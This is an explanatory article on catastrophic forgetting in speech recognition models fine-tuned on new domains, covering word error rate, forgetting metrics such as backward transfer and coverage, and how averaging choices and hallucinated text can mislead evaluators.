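# Catastrophic forgetting in speech recognition models updated on new domains, and how it is measured

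## Speech recognition models, domains and fine-tuning

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts recorded speech into text. It is used for captions, dictation, transcripts of meetings and phone calls, and voice assistants. Present-day recognisers are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Small models have a few hundred million parameters, and the largest have billions. A training procedure adjusts the parameters, example by example, until the model's output matches existing transcripts.

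Developers can fine-tune a speech recognition model on new kinds of audio, such as the speech of one region, a hospital's dictation or calls to one company. This usually improves accuracy on the new audio but often reduces it on the kinds of audio the model handled before. Researchers call a large drop catastrophic forgetting.

### One utterance through a recogniser

Whisper, a family of speech recognition models that OpenAI released in 2022, is a convenient example because many later experiments start from it. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022) describes its parts.

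The three-second recording enters as 48,000 measurements, 16,000 per second. The software slides a 25-millisecond window along them in steps of 10 milliseconds, and at each position it computes the sound's energy in each of 80 frequency bands. Each position gives one frame, so the recording becomes about 300 frames of 80 numbers each.

The encoder turns these frames into internal features, with one list of numbers for every 20 milliseconds of sound. Two convolution layers first combine each frame with its neighbours and halve the sequence's length. A stack of transformer layers (12 in the Small model, 32 in the Large one) then recalculates the numbers at every position using the numbers at all the others, so the features for a mumbled "the" depend on the sounds around it.

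The decoder turns the features into text one word piece at a time. A word piece is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one, and the English-only Whisper models have a vocabulary of about 50,000 of them. At each step, the decoder uses the encoder's features and the pieces produced so far to assign a probability to every piece in the vocabulary. After "send the contract to", both the sound and the preceding words affect whether "Anna" or "an" gets the higher probability. The simplest procedure appends the most probable piece and repeats the step until the most probable item is a marker that ends the text.

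Training uses a single number, the loss, to measure how wrong the output is. For a decoder like Whisper's, the loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the decoder gave the correct next piece, averaged over the transcript. If the correct piece is "Anna" and the decoder gave it a probability of 0.5, that piece contributes 0.69; at 0.01 it contributes 4.6.

Other recognisers have no separate decoder and are trained with the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss. For each frame, a single layer on top of the encoder outputs a probability for each piece and for an extra "blank" symbol. The software merges repeats and then deletes blanks, so many frame-by-frame sequences reduce to the same text. For example, "nn_i_nne" and "n_iinn_e", where "_" is the blank, both reduce to "nine". The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of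 all sequences that reduce to the correct transcript, so nobody has to mark when each sound occurs.

Both designs are in everyday use. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues maintain a public ranking, *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), which held 86 recognisers in March 2026. Models that combined a convolution-and-transformer encoder with a transformer decoder had the lowest average error, while CTC models were far faster. Some of the most accurate systems use a full language model as the decoder, which makes them large and slow. IBM's encoder-only recogniser, described in *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (2026), has 470 million parameters and was the fastest on the same ranking in September 2026. A developer can also put either a CTC output layer or a decoder on the same encoder, as Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) does for more than 1,600 languages. The encoder and the decoder can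 therefore be updated separately.

### Word error rate

The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER). Software lines up the recogniser's output with a reference transcript in the way that needs the fewest corrections, and counts three kinds of error:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words in the reference. Take a sentence of ten words:

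- Spoken: send the signed contract to Anna before noon on Friday
- Recognised: send the sign contract to an Anna before noon Friday

The output has one substitution ("sign" for "signed"), one insertion ("an") and one deletion ("on"), so the WER is 3/10, or 30%. Some studies apply the same formula to characters instead of words and report a character error rate (CER). Evaluators usually remove punctuation and convert the text to lowercase first, so that differences in punctuation and capitalization don't count as errors.

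Word error rate (WER) can exceed 100% because the denominator counts only the words in the reference, while a recogniser can insert any number of extra words. If a speaker says "thank you" and the output is "thank you very much for watching", four insertions over two reference words give a WER of 200%. In *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026), Whisper's large-v3 model scored 128.4% on read sentences in dysarthric speech, where a motor disorder blurs the articulation. A handful of recordings can also push the mean above 100%. In *MoDiCoL*, Pekarek Rosin, Kerzel and Wermter (2026) ran a small Whisper model on recordings with specialised vocabulary and unscripted talk and got a mean WER of 141.73% but a median of 42.86%. They attribute much of that gap to hallucination, in which the model produces fluent text with no counterpart in the audio.

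### Domains

A domain is a kind of speech data with its own statistics, defined by features such as accent, dialect, speaker group, microphone, noise, topic or speaking style. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the standard textbook, lists the main ways in which speech varies. People talk more slowly and clearly to a machine, or when reading aloud, than they do to each other. A headset in a quiet room gives a cleaner signal than a distant microphone on a street. A system trained only on adults with a standard accent has trouble recognizing children and speakers with regional accents. The textbook also gives rough error rates, from different systems and from around 2023 and 2024, that indicate how much accuracy varies across these conditions.

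| Test recordings | What they contain | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, "clean" part | Volunteers reading books aloud | 1.4 |
| Switchboard | Phone calls between strangers | 5.8 |
| AMI | Group meetings | 11 |
| CORAAL | Interviews with African American speakers | 16.2 |
| CHiME-6 | Dinner parties, distant microphones | 25.5 |

The best systems have improved since. On the ranking that Srivastav and colleagues run, the leader in March 2026 averaged 5.42% over a mixture of audiobooks, meetings, earnings calls, lectures and parliamentary speeches. The unevenness between domains has not gone away, though, and it shows up inside a single model. The small Whisper model that Pekarek Rosin and colleagues tested had a mean WER of 7.42% on clean read speech by healthy adults and 47.62% on recordings with noise, babble and distant microphones. (Three quarters of their collection is synthetic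 speech, so those figures describe the model better than they describe any real street or ward.)

Domains usually differ in several ways at once. A company that opens a call centre in another country gets a new accent, new telephone lines and new product names, and a rise in the error rate does not show which of the three caused it. Many studies also treat a new language as a new domain, because the model learns it by the same procedure.

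### Fine-tuning, and why it happens in sequence

Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the software takes a batch of recordings, calculates the gradient (for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly) and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss on the batch, and η for the step size, or learning rate. Training from scratch starts this process from random values. Fine-tuning is the same process with a different starting point, the parameters of an existing recogniser, and a different set of recordings, those of the new domain.

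Fine-tuning works very well on the domain it targets. Radford and colleagues built Whisper hoping that broad enough training would make fine-tuning unnecessary, and for ordinary speech it often does. For dysarthric speech, however, fine-tuning on 1.4 hours of suitable recordings cut the word error rate on read sentences from 128.4% to 15.8%, and 22.5 hours cut it to 10.7%. Operators who serve these speakers therefore have a strong reason to fine-tune.

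Operators seldom fine-tune a model only once. They might adapt it to a new region, for example, then a new device, then a new line of business, with each update starting from the parameters left by the last. This is sequential fine-tuning, and researchers call each domain's data set in the sequence a task. At every stage the loss covers only the current task, so a step that improves the model on new recordings can ruin its performance on earlier ones without being penalized.

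An alternative to fine-tuning on the new domain alone is joint training, in which the developer trains the model on recordings from all domains together. Researchers usually use its results as the reference for what is attainable, although a model specialised for one domain can do better on that domain. There are three common reasons not to train jointly.

Some of the old recordings are private, since a voice identifies its owner. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) name privacy rules and storage limits as the main obstacles to keeping raw audio for later training in *Rethinking Continual Learning for Speech and Audio*. A bank or hospital may have to delete recordings after a fixed period, leaving it with only the model trained on them.

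OpenAI released Whisper's parameters and the code to run it, but not its training data, as Jurafsky and Martin point out. Anyone who adapts Whisper therefore starts without the hundreds of thousands of hours of speech it was trained on.

Even when the earlier data are available, training on them again takes a lot of computation. Whisper's first release was trained on 680,000 hours of audio. According to *DiCoW* (2025), a later version, large-v3-turbo, used 1 million hours with loosely matched transcripts and 4 million hours with transcripts produced by another Whisper model. To repeat even the first of these training runs, an operator with 20 new hours of dictation would have to process 34,000 old hours for each new one. In *CGaLore*, Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2026) therefore define the practical problem as one where the earlier data are either gone or impractical to reuse at scale, which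 is the usual situation for a company or laboratory that downloads a large public model.

### Two meanings of "streaming"

The word "streaming" has two unrelated uses in this field. In product descriptions it nearly always means low-latency transcription, in which the recogniser outputs words while the person is still talking, as live captions require. The recogniser's parameters can stay fixed, in which case no forgetting occurs.

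In continual learning, the study of models that keep learning as new data come in, "streaming" describes the training data. Recordings arrive over time and the model trains on each batch only once. In the hardest version, no label marks where one domain ends and the next begins. Pekarek Rosin and colleagues use the word in this sense for an experiment in which the model trained on one recording at a time and used each only once. Forgetting depends on this sense of streaming, not on whether the system transcribes speech as it arrives. A system can be streaming in one sense without the other. A live captioning service can run for years on frozen parameters, and a recogniser that transcribes whole files overnight can learn from each day's calls.

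### Catastrophic interference, 1989 to the present

The problem is older than neural speech recognisers of this kind. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 addition facts involving the number one (1 + 1 up to 9 + 1, and the reverse order) until it answered them all correctly, and then trained it on the corresponding facts for the number two. French's 1999 review of the first decade of work, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of practice on the twos. Five rounds later they were at 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none right. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually. In 1990 Roger Ratcliff found the same abrupt loss in a range of networks and memory tasks. McCloskey and Cohen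 called the effect catastrophic interference, but "catastrophic forgetting" is now the more common name.

French attributed catastrophic forgetting to the way a neural network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of parameters. Sharing parameters lets the network generalise to cases it has not met, but it also means that learning anything new alters what is already stored. Catastrophic forgetting is a severe form of the stability–plasticity problem, in which a learning system must be plastic enough to learn new material and stable enough to keep the old. A lookup table is perfectly stable but cannot generalise, whereas a network that trains freely on each new data set is prone to losing what it learned before.

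Speech recognisers clearly show the trade-off between learning a new domain and retaining old ones. In *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition*, Xiao, Mahmudi and colleagues (2026) adapted Whisper's Small model to Lelepa, an Indigenous Pacific language, using only about three and a half hours of speech. Updating all the parameters gave a CER of 27.27% on Lelepa but raised the WER on English audiobooks from 15.68% to 26.24%. Updating only a small set of added parameters in the decoder raised the English WER less, to 18.27%, but gave a worse CER on Lelepa, 34.68%.

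Speech researchers began studying catastrophic forgetting closely around 2019. Xue, Han and colleagues (2019), in *A Multi-Task Learning Framework for Overcoming the Catastrophic Forgetting in Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained a CTC recogniser on audiobooks and then fine-tuned it on 300 hours of telephone calls. Its character error rate (CER) on audiobooks rose from 11.7% to 90.0%, mostly during the first pass through the calls. Chang, Lee and Lee described higher error on earlier data sets as the natural consequence of fine-tuning for a new environment (*Towards Lifelong Learning of End-to-End ASR*, 2021).

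There was some reason to hope that larger models would avoid catastrophic forgetting. French's review cites 1993 work by Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington, who first trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain and found that later learning no longer caused catastrophic forgetting. The new items resembled what the network had already learned, so learning them disrupted little. Whisper was pretrained on a scale that was impossible in 1993, and language is also highly regular.

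Whisper still forgets when fine-tuned, though less completely. Plantinga, Yoo and Dhir (2023), in *Continual Learning for End-to-End ASR by Averaging Domain Experts*, fine-tuned an English-only Whisper model of 241 million parameters on recordings of companies' earnings calls. To limit forgetting, they used only a tenth of the available calls and gave the decoder and the encoder layers nearer the sound input a lower learning rate than the encoder's top layer. The word error rate (WER) on earnings calls fell from 4.94% to 2.87%. On audiobooks it rose from 3.35% to 5.50% for the cleaner recordings and from 7.55% to 11.1% for the harder ones. Testing only on earnings calls would have shown errors falling by two fifths and missed the increase on audiobooks.

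## What counts as forgetting and how it is calculated

Forgetting is a rise in a recogniser's error on an earlier domain caused by training on a later one. To detect it, an evaluator keeps test recordings from every domain out of training and transcribes them with the model before and after the later training. The recordings, reference transcripts and scoring rules stay the same, so a change in word error rate (WER) must come from the change in the parameters. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) sets no threshold for calling such a rise catastrophic.

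### Failures that look like forgetting

A high final error on an old domain can have several causes, and the score alone doesn't separate them. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2026), in *Efficient Rehearsal for Continual Learning in ASR via Singular Value Tuning*, took a model that had learned from audiobooks and fine-tuned it on four more sets of recordings, each with its own combination of accent and microphone. On the set with British accents, the model's WER was 19.4% before training on that set, 4.7% straight afterwards, and 19.6% after training on the other three. The model had learned the domain well and then lost everything it had gained, but someone who compared only the first and last figures would conclude that it had never learned the domain.

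The last set in that sequence, with Indian accents, is a case of incomplete learning. The starting model had a WER of 32.9% on it. Plain fine-tuning reduced this to 4.9%, but a method that takes a weighted mean of the parameters before and after each update reduced it only to 12.2%. No training followed this set, so the extra 7.3 points cannot be forgetting.

Testing a model on recordings it was trained on can hide forgetting, because the model may have overfitted, meaning that it does well on those recordings and poorly on fresh ones of the same kind. In 2022 Vander Eeckt and Van hamme, in *Continual Learning for Monolingual End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained a model on Dutch from the Netherlands and kept 500 of the training utterances. Before any later training, the model's WER was 10.7% on those 500 and 27.1% on test recordings. They then fine-tuned the model on Belgian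 Dutch while mixing the 500 utterances back in, a method called replay. Its WER on the stored utterances fell to 0.0% because it had memorised them, which would look like improvement on the old domain, but its WER on the test recordings rose to 32.7%. Fine-tuning without replay gave 33.0%, so this simple kind of replay had prevented almost no forgetting.

A model may also do poorly on a domain because it never learned it. The Open Whisper-style Speech Model (OWSM), a multilingual recogniser pretrained on 180,000 hours of speech in 151 languages, has a WER of 45.7% on a corpus of interviews, lectures and broadcasts from the Netherlands and 37.9% on the Flemish part of the same corpus. Both scores are from the released model before any update, so they reflect a gap in its training rather than forgetting.

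### Frozen models and updates that help

A measure of forgetting needs a measure of learning beside it, because a frozen model, whose parameters never change, is perfect by the definition above even though it learns nothing. A frozen model can also have better overall accuracy than an updated one. In the Dutch and Flemish experiment worked through below, the frozen model's WER averages 23.9% over five domains, compared with 28.9% for the model trained on both new domains. An operator who needs Flemish transcripts would still choose the trained model, because its WER on Flemish is 13.6%, compared with 37.9% for the frozen model.

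Later training can also lower the error on an old domain, which researchers call positive backward transfer. When Vander Eeckt and Van hamme fine-tuned OWSM on the two Dutch corpora, its WER on a different set of Dutch recordings, which had been part of its pretraining, fell from 15.4% to 9.6%, while its WER on English rose from 13.4% to 24.3%. Because one update can have opposite effects on different domains, the definition has to apply to each domain separately. The Dutch improvement is easy to explain, because new Dutch recordings teach the model more Dutch. More surprisingly, *Weight Factorization and Centralization for Continual Learning in Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that errors fell on German, Arabic and Turkish test sets after the researchers merged several separately trained updates into one model, although the new training data did not cover those languages.

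Forgetting is defined relative to an earlier domain, but people outside the developer may not know what a pretrained model was trained on. OWSM's pretraining data are publicly known, so researchers can pick old domains that the model was certainly trained on. OpenAI has not released Whisper's training data, so an evaluator has to treat any domain that the released model handles well as an old one.

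### The table R(i,j)

Nearly every measure of forgetting starts from a table with a row for each stage of training and a column for each domain. The entry R(i,j) is the word error rate (WER) on domain j after the model has trained on domains 1 through i. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced the table for image classifiers and filled it with accuracies, but speech researchers usually use error rates.

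The worked example comes from Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Continual Learning for Automatic Speech Recognition*. They fine-tuned OWSM on Netherlands Dutch and then on Flemish, with no protection against forgetting. English, German and Spanish are the old domains because OWSM's pretraining data include them. The table shows WER in per cent, and its middle row includes only the score needed for the calculations below.

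| Stage | English | German | Spanish | Netherlands Dutch | Flemish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 13.4 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 45.7 | 37.9 |
| After Netherlands Dutch | | | | 22.4 | |
| After Flemish | 24.3 | 57.3 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 13.6 |

R(j,j), on the table's diagonal, is the model's score on domain j right after training on it. This score is 22.4 for Netherlands Dutch and 13.6 for Flemish. The three pretraining languages have no stage of their own, so their scores in the released model are used instead. Scores further down a column show how later training changed the model's performance on that domain. Scores above the diagonal, such as the 37.9 for Flemish in the released model, show how well the model handles a domain before training on it.

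An evaluator can test the model more than once per training domain. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato describe the extreme case, in which the table has a row for every training example. Each column can then be plotted as a curve that shows when the model learned a domain and when it began to forget it.

### Average WER

The simplest summary is the mean of the latest row, over the T domains learned so far:

Average WER = (1/T) · Σ R(T,j), for j = 1 to T

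For the model above, (24.3 + 57.3 + 21.7 + 27.7 + 13.6) / 5 gives 28.9%. The released model's row gives 23.9%. (The paper prints 22.48 for that row, but its five scores do not average to that.)

Average WER depends on both learning and retention, so a method that leaves the model unchanged cannot score well if the new domains were difficult enough at the start. However, a poor average alone does not show whether the model learned the new domains but forgot the old ones, or retained the old ones but failed to learn the new ones.

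The mean also gives every domain equal weight, whatever its share of real use, and it can combine different error rates. *CL-MASR* (Della Libera, Mousavi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark in which recognisers learn ten new languages one after another, averages the character error rate for Chinese and Japanese, where word boundaries are unclear, with the WER for the other languages.

Average WER also describes only one stage. Some studies therefore average it again over all stages to get an average incremental WER, which can rank methods differently. In the tests by Pekarek Rosin and colleagues, replay with a store of 10% of the old data had the best final average, 17.31%, and an incremental average of 22.83%. A method that restricts the direction of each parameter update had the best incremental average, 21.19%, but a final average of 26.87%. The incremental average matters to an operator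 who uses the model throughout the sequence, but not to one who will deploy only the last version.

### Backward transfer

Backward transfer (BWT) isolates what happened to the old domains. It compares each domain's error straight after learning with its error now, and averages the differences over all domains except the last:

BWT = (1/(T−1)) · Σ [R(j,j) − R(T,j)], for j = 1 to T−1

The last domain drops out because no training followed it. In the Dutch and Flemish example the old domains changed as follows:

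- English: 24.3 − 13.4 = 10.9 points worse
- German: 57.3 − 11.3 = 46.0 points worse
- Spanish: 21.7 − 11.3 = 10.4 points worse
- Netherlands Dutch: 27.7 − 22.4 = 5.3 points worse

The rises in error add up to 72.6, and dividing by four gives 18.15, which the paper rounds to 18.2. The published figure is −18.2 because the formula subtracts the new error from the old one.

No domain's loss in this example was near the mean of about 18 points. German lost 46.0 points, almost two thirds of the total, and the other three lost 11 or fewer. The mean also doesn't account for each domain's starting error. English and Spanish lost nearly the same number of points, but Spanish started with a lower error, so its errors rose by 92%, compared with 81% for English. An operator with Spanish-speaking or German-speaking customers would learn more from the column for that language than from the mean.

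Improvements also cancel losses in backward transfer. In the test where OWSM's error fell by 5.8 points on one Dutch set and rose by 10.9 on English, the Dutch gain offsets more than half of the English loss. A backward transfer near zero can therefore mean that nothing changed or that large gains and losses balanced.

The result also depends on what counts as one domain. In CL-MASR, Della Libera and colleagues start from ten languages that the model already knows and treat them as a single task. Grouping English, German and Spanish the same way here would give their mean rise of 22.4 points the same weight as the 5.3 points for Netherlands Dutch, so backward transfer would be −13.9 for the same model and transcripts.

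The most serious weakness of backward transfer is that a model can score well on it by learning little. The frozen model has a backward transfer of exactly zero. The weight-averaging method that reached only 12.2% on the Indian-accented set had a backward transfer of −0.1 over that whole sequence, against −9.0 for plain fine-tuning. In the 2022 Dutch study, the method with the smallest loss on old domains had a worse average WER than plain fine-tuning. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato recommend backward transfer mainly for choosing between models with similar average accuracy, which is the safest way to use it.

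### Positive or negative

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato subtract the old accuracy from the new one. Accuracy falls when a model forgets, so forgetting gives a negative value. Word error rate (WER) rises when a model forgets, so researchers who use it must either keep the order of subtraction, which makes forgetting positive, or reverse the order to keep it negative.

Vander Eeckt and Van hamme, like Della Libera and colleagues, reverse the subtraction so that a negative value still means forgetting. *A Study on Regularization-Based Continual Learning Methods for Indic ASR* (2025) gets the same result by converting each WER to an accuracy, 1 − WER, and applying the original formula. It describes WER as lying between 0 and 1, but WER can exceed 1. The "accuracy" is then negative, though the subtraction still works.

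Pekarek Rosin and colleagues keep the original order of subtraction but use WERs, so a positive value means forgetting. In their table, plain fine-tuning has a backward transfer of +24.55, which under the other papers' convention would mean a large improvement on old domains. They mark the desirable direction beside each measure, and readers comparing papers need to look for such a mark each time. If there is none, the sign for plain fine-tuning usually shows which convention a paper uses, since that method is the most likely to forget.

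### Loss from the best earlier score

Backward transfer uses only the score straight after learning and the latest score, and ignores everything in between. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, proposed a forgetting measure that starts from the best score the model ever had on the domain. Written for error rates, where the best score is the lowest, it is:

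F(j) = [lowest R(l,j) at any earlier stage l] − R(T,j), with the sign reversed so that a loss is positive

F(j) is the current error on domain j minus the lowest earlier error on that domain, and the overall measure is the mean of F(j) over the old domains.

Their example follows accuracy on the first of four tasks, which is 0.7 after the first stage, 0.8 after the second, 0.6 after the third and 0.5 after the fourth. Backward transfer compares the final 0.5 with the initial 0.7, a loss of 0.2. The forgetting measure compares it with the peak of 0.8, a loss of 0.3. Training on the second task had improved accuracy on the first, and the later tasks erased that gain along with part of the original learning.

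The forgetting measure requires more scores than backward transfer. With eleven tasks, as in CL-MASR, backward transfer needs 20 scores, two for each of the ten old tasks. The forgetting measure needs 110, because it uses each old task's score at all eleven stages. It also tends to give larger losses, because the lowest of many scores on a small test set is partly luck.

Pekarek Rosin and colleagues report both measures, with opposite signs. Plain fine-tuning has a backward transfer of +24.55 and a forgetting measure of −24.55, and they give zero as the target for the forgetting measure. With replay from the larger store, the figures are +1.78 and −1.95. The loss is slightly larger when measured from the best earlier score, which means that at least one domain improved for a while after the model had learned it.

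Both measures are differences between scores. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) objects to this in principle because, in image classification, a fall in accuracy may reflect confusion between similar classes, which the difference counts as forgetting. The paper instead tracks how the model's confusion about each test image changes when a new task arrives. A speech evaluator could do something similar by counting the utterances that the model transcribed correctly before an update and incorrectly after it. This would distinguish a model that fails on a few recordings from one that makes a few more mistakes across all of them.

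### Forward transfer

Forward transfer measures whether earlier training helps with a new domain. Papers share this aim but calculate forward transfer differently, as the table shows.

| Source | Score on the new domain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | Before training on it | A network with random parameters |
| *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) | Before training on it | The starting model, before the whole sequence |
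| Della Libera and colleagues | After training on it | A model fine-tuned on that domain alone |
| Vander Eeckt and Van hamme, 2022 | After training on it | Plain sequential fine-tuning at the same stage |

The random baseline makes sense for a classifier, where guessing among ten digits gives about 10% accuracy. A recogniser with random parameters gets practically every word wrong, so almost any trained model would show very large forward transfer. The starting model is a stricter baseline and suits pretrained recognisers better. Comparing against it would show, for example, whether training on Netherlands Dutch had already brought OWSM's error on Flemish below 37.9%.

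Della Libera and colleagues, whose domains are new languages, take the WER of a model fine-tuned only on the new language and subtract the WER of the sequentially trained model on that language. A positive result means that the earlier languages helped. They don't use the score before training because a recogniser can seldom transcribe a language it hasn't been trained on.

The 2022 version of forward transfer uses plain fine-tuning as the baseline, so plain fine-tuning always scores zero, however much or little the earlier domains helped. For any other method, the score shows only whether that method learns new domains better or worse than plain fine-tuning does. A forward transfer of −1 may therefore measure different things in two papers.

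### Intransigence

Chaudhry and colleagues also gave a name to the failure to learn: intransigence. It is the shortfall on a new domain against a model that trained jointly on all the data so far:

Intransigence = R(t,t) − R_joint(t)

Here R_joint(t) is the joint model's WER on domain t. Larger values mean that the sequential model learned the domain less well, and negative values mean that it learned the domain better than the joint model did.

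Chaudhry and colleagues allow an approximate reference for intransigence when joint training takes too much computation. In the Dutch example, separately fine-tuned models can serve as that reference. The frozen OWSM model falls short of them by 23.3 points on Netherlands Dutch (45.7 against 22.4) and by 24.3 on Flemish (37.9 against 13.6). Intransigence measures this shortfall, which the frozen model's backward transfer of zero does not reflect.

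Improving one of the two measures tends to worsen the other, as the stability–plasticity problem would suggest. Della Libera and colleagues found that a method that penalises changes to important parameters prevented forgetting well but made it hard for the model to learn new languages. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023) accordingly groups the standard measures under overall performance, stability on old tasks and plasticity on new ones.

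Intransigence measures how well the model learned each domain at the time of training, so a model that learns every domain and later forgets it still scores perfectly. The sign convention again differs between papers. Pekarek Rosin and colleagues subtract in the opposite order from CL-MASR, so their value of 26.88 for plain fine-tuning means that it learned new domains much better than joint training did. In CL-MASR, the same value would mean a severe failure to learn.

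### Coverage

Coverage expresses a method's average WER as a position between plain fine-tuning, which usually forgets the most, and joint training. Houston and Kirchhoff, in *Continual Learning for Multi-Dialect Acoustic Models*, introduced it in 2020 for a model that learned American, British, Australian and Indian English in turn:

Coverage = 1 − (WER_method − WER_joint) / (WER_fine-tuned − WER_joint)

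In their example, a joint model is at 25%, a fine-tuned model at 35% and a method at 28%. The method closes seven of the ten points between the fine-tuned and joint models, so its coverage is 70%.

Coverage makes results on easy and hard sequences look comparable, but a high percentage is easier to reach when the gap between plain fine-tuning and joint training is bigger. Houston and Kirchhoff's best method covered 47.6% of the gap after Australian English and 65.2% after Indian English, even though its average WER rose from 21.2% to 26.7% and its distance from joint training grew from 2.8 points to 6.7. Its coverage rose because plain fine-tuning became much worse, with average WER rising from 23.8% to 39.5%.

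Coverage is negative for any method that does worse than plain fine-tuning, and it exceeds 100% for any that beats joint training. In Pekarek Rosin and colleagues' experiment, the joint model averaged 27.24%, plain fine-tuning 34.14%, and the best replay method 17.31%, which would give the replay method a coverage of 244%. A figure that high reflects the weak joint baseline more than the method, which is a good reason to read the three averages before the percentage.

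### Match error rate

All these measures inherit a defect of WER, which has no upper limit. One domain on which the model starts inventing text can swamp a mean over many others. Javed, Bhogale and Khapra (2025), in *NIRANTAR*, a benchmark of Indian languages and districts, therefore use the match error rate (MER), which Morris and colleagues proposed in 2004. It adds the correctly recognised words, H, to the denominator along with every error:

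MER = (S + D + I) / (H + S + D + I)

S, D and I are the same counts as in WER. The denominator now includes all the errors, so MER always lies between 0 and 1. In the earlier example of "thank you" followed by four invented words, the WER was 200%, but the MER is 4/6, or 67%. When there are no insertions, the two rates are identical.

The choice between WER and MER can have a large effect on backward transfer. Suppose a model at first gets 20 of the 100 spoken words in a test set wrong by substitution, so that WER and MER are both 20%. After an update, it makes the same 20 substitutions and also inserts 180 words, which raises WER to 200% and MER to 200/280, or 71%. If results on three other old domains have not changed, backward transfer averaged over the four domains is −45 points with WER and about −13 with MER.

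Javed and colleagues prefer MER because its fixed range makes evaluation more standardised, but MER grows more and more slowly as a transcript gets worse. If the model in the example inserted 360 words instead of 180, its WER would rise from 200% to 380%, while its MER would rise only from 71% to 83%. Those 180 extra invented words would matter a good deal to a captioning service that publishes whatever the model outputs. MER points and WER points are also different units once there are insertions, so a backward transfer of −5 in NIRANTAR and one of −5 in CL-MASR don't represent the same loss.

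## What can make a forgetting score misleading

Two evaluators can test the same updated recogniser and disagree about whether it forgot anything, because the score depends partly on how they average the results, which recordings they use and when they run the tests. Any of these choices can change the size of a loss or make it look like a gain.

### Invented text

Pekarek Rosin and colleagues tested Whisper's Small model on their MoDiCoL recordings before training it on any of them. The mean word error rate (WER) was 75.04%, but the median was 16.67%, so on half of the utterances the model got at most about one word in six wrong. Much of the difference between the mean and the median comes from text the model invented.

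| MoDiCoL recordings | Mean WER (%) | Median WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean read speech | 7.42 | 0.00 |
| Noise and distant microphones | 47.62 | 14.29 |
| Children, elderly and impaired speakers, new accents | 87.28 | 28.57 |
| Specialised vocabulary, unscripted talk | 141.73 | 42.86 |
| Several of these changes at once | 43.37 | 20.00 |

The ranking of the conditions depends on whether it is based on the mean or the median. Recordings that combine several changes are slightly easier by the mean than those with only noise and distance, but harder by the median.

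Short utterances make the problem worse. Suppose a recogniser makes one error in each of nine ten-word utterances and adds 20 invented words to a tenth utterance that has only two. The mean of the ten WERs is 109% and the median is 10%. Dividing the 29 errors by the 92 spoken words gives 31.5%. A forgetting score is the difference between two such figures, so most of it can come from a few utterances where the recogniser starts or stops inventing words.

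Unlike the mean, the median can hide severe errors that affect few recordings. If an update makes the recogniser invent text in one recording out of twenty, the median barely changes, although users would notice. *Continual Learning for On-Device Speech Recognition using Disentangled Conformers* (2022) takes the median across speakers, which limits the influence of any one speaker but can also miss a severe loss that affects a minority. It is safer to report the mean, the median and the share of utterances with a WER above 100%.

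WER detects invented text poorly. In *HALAS* (2026), human annotators marked passages that several recent recognisers had invented. The rate of invented text ranged from 21.4% to 43.8% depending on the model, and some of it appeared in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%. WER separated invented text from ordinary errors only when the insertions were extremely long.

Recordings without speech give a more direct test, because any text the model outputs is invented. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Whisper produced text in 40.3% of 301,317 runs on such audio. Outputs that occurred more than once made up two thirds of these cases, so an evaluator can also search for known phrases. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) requires, as one of its acceptance criteria, that the model output no text on a fixed set of silent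 and noisy clips. Testing a model on a set like this before and after each update would show whether the update made it invent text more often.

The decoding software can also affect the comparison. According to Plantinga and colleagues, Whisper's standard code checks whether a transcript compresses unusually well, which is a sign that the decoder is repeating itself, and whether the model gave its own words a low probability. If either is true, it generates the transcript again with different settings. If an evaluator uses these checks for the old model but not for the new one, the new model's extra errors can look like forgetting.

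### Averages across domains

Average WER can improve while every old domain gets worse. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme fine-tuned the multilingual model OWSM on two sets of English speech by non-native speakers, with no protection against forgetting. Average WER over the three old domains and the two new sets fell from 12.18% to 11.60%, but WER rose from 13.4% to 21.0% on the original English test, from 11.3% to 17.1% on German and from 11.3% to 15.9% on Spanish. The average fell because WER on the new sets dropped from 8.2% to 1.7% and from 16.7% to 2.3%.

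Domains with very high error rates distort the average in another way, because even a modest relative change in them amounts to many points. Plantinga and colleagues therefore summarise their results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n error rates together and takes the nth root:

Geometric mean WER = (WER₁ · WER₂ · … · WERₙ)^(1/n)

The choice of mean reverses the result for one of the tested models, a 121-million-parameter recogniser trained with the CTC loss and fine-tuned on 2.7 hours of dinner-party conversation.

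| Test recordings | WER before (%) | WER after (%) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings calls | 5.47 | 7.01 | +28% |
| Interviews with African American speakers | 28.6 | 25.3 | −12% |
| Dinner parties | 70.7 | 47.3 | −33% |
| Audiobooks, cleaner | 2.15 | 3.15 | +47% |
| Audiobooks, harder | 4.48 | 6.95 | +55% |
| Arithmetic mean | 22.3 | 17.9 | −19% |
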